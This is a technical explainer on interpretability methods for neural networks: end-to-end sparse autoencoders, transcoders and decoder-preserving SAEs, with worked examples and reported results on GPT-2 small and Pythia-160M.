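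Without the squared-error term, the decoder is underconstrained. In the example, (u, v), (0, v) and (100, v) all give the same output, so the output does not constrain what the decoder writes along u. If u and v always rise and fall together, a latent could even read u and write v, although the network never connects them. The squared-error term rules out most of these choices by keeping x̂ close to x.

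Recovered loss is a reasonable check on an SAE trained without using the network's output. It is also close to the training objective of an end-to-end SAE, so a high score there is expected and is weaker evidence that the features are faithful. Neither kind of training directly optimizes for interpretability.

Deshpande (2026), in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, attributes this combination of losses to Braun and colleagues (2024). He cites a 2025 paper by Karvonen for an alternative that takes less compute, which trains an SAE normally and then briefly fine-tunes it on both KL and squared error. This recovers much of the benefit of full end-to-end training.

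### Transcoders

A transcoder learns to imitate a layer. Its encoder reads the layer's input x, and its decoder predicts the layer's output y:

ŷ = W_dec ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc) + b_dec

loss = ‖y − ŷ‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ

In a transcoder, the encoder vectors lie in the layer's input space and the decoder vectors in its output space, so they no longer have a reason to be equal. For example, a layer with a single neuron that reads the first coordinate and writes to the second maps the input (3, 5) to (0, 3). A transcoder latent with encoder vector (1, 0) and decoder vector (0, 1) reproduces this exactly, although the two vectors are orthogonal. A tied latent could not, because it can only write in the direction it reads. The milder constraint of aligned training would also fail, because it would change the encoder vector to (1, 1), which gives 8 instead of 3 on this input.

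An SAE trained on this layer's output would have a latent for (0, 1), which would show what the layer wrote but not which part of the input caused it. A transcoder latent describes both, so researchers can use transcoders to trace a computation through several layers. If an earlier latent with decoder vector dᵢ has the value zᵢ, its direct contribution to the reading of a later latent with encoder vector wⱼ is zᵢ(dᵢ·wⱼ), ignoring any normalisation in between. The dot product depends only on the weights, so it is the same for every input.

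Haufe's formula has a counterpart for transcoders. If the codes z are fixed and y is the layer's output, the best dictionary is Cov(y, z) Cov(z)⁻¹, whose columns are the output directions associated with each latent's reading of the input. Training still favors absorption, because when the layer simply passes on a parent and child feature, using one latent to write both lowers the sparsity penalty.

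*Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) favours transcoders on interpretability. Comparisons of recovered loss need more care, because SAEs often replace the whole residual stream, while a transcoder replaces only one layer's contribution to it. Suppose the network's loss is 3.0 and either replacement raises it to 3.1. If setting the residual stream to zero raises the loss to 11.0, the SAE's recovered loss is 99%. If deleting the one layer raises the loss only to 3.4, the transcoder's recovered loss is 75%, even though both replacements increase the loss by the same amount. A fair comparison would use an SAE trained on the same layer's output. Even then, the transcoder's task is harder, because it has to compute that output from the layer's input, while the SAE only has to compress it.

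### Decoder-preserving SAEs

Many researchers want to know whether they can still read a property from the reconstruction with a linear classifier or regression. Squared error and sparsity do not determine this. Deshpande shows this with two reconstructions that preserve different readouts. His numbers correspond to the activations (1, 0) and (0, 1). One reconstruction lengthens the first to (1.5, 0), and the other lengthens the second to (0, 1.5). Both have a squared error of 0.25 and one active latent per input.

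The readout is a ridge regression, which penalises large weights. For n activations in the rows of X, its predictions for a target y are K_X y, where

K_X = X(XᵀX + nλI)⁻¹Xᵀ

and λ is the ridge penalty. With λ = 0.5, a readout of the first activation's label predicts 0.50 from the original data and 0.69 from the first reconstruction, a squared difference of 0.037. It predicts 0.50 from the second reconstruction, so there is no difference. For a readout of the second activation's label, the results are the other way round.

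A decoder-preserving SAE adds the squared difference between K_X y and K_X̂ y, averaged over many targets y, to its training loss. ("Decoder" here means the readout, not the SAE's own decoder.) In a simplified case without sparsity, losing a direction with total squared size σ² increases squared error by σ² but increases the new term by (σ²/(σ² + nλ))². With nλ = 1, losing a direction with σ² = 9 increases the new term by 0.81, and losing one with σ² = 1 increases it by 0.25, so the larger direction matters about three times as much instead of nine. If all targets count equally, the new term still ranks directions in the same order as PCA. If the researcher gives targets along the smaller direction four times the weight, losing that direction increases the term by 1.00, so it takes priority.

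In a test on synthetic data, Deshpande gave extra weight to a family of weak features. The median error on new combinations of those features fell from 0.176 to 0.133, with no visible loss in reconstruction.

He then trained three pairs of SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 small, using random targets and no task labels. Each SAE had 16,384 latents, with about 32 active per input. The new term reduced the difference between readouts by 10.6% to 11.4% and reconstruction error by 0.06% to 0.31%. These results were partly by design, because he had chosen the smallest weight on the new term that, in a preliminary run, reduced the difference by at least 10% without raising reconstruction error by more than 1%. Eight times that weight reduced the difference by about 24% but raised reconstruction error by about 7%. The new term made each training step about 21% slower.

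The improvement did not extend to every readout. About two-thirds of random targets were clearly better preserved, and about a tenth were clearly worse.

Deshpande states that the guarantee covers only readouts refitted on the reconstructions. If every reconstruction is a rotated copy of the original activation, a refitted readout makes exactly the same predictions, but the network's later layers have fixed weights and would produce the wrong outputs. He therefore keeps squared error in the loss.

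When he inserted the reconstructions into GPT-2, the KL from the original predictions on ordinary text was 1% to 3% lower than with standard SAEs, but accuracy on sentences like "Kristi gave it to" was 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points lower. In a separate pair of SAEs for Pythia-160M, classifiers limited to five latents also did slightly worse, with an AUROC 0.004 lower. Preserving the information that a new readout can recover from the whole activation evidently does not concentrate that information in a few latents, as someone looking for interpretable features would need.
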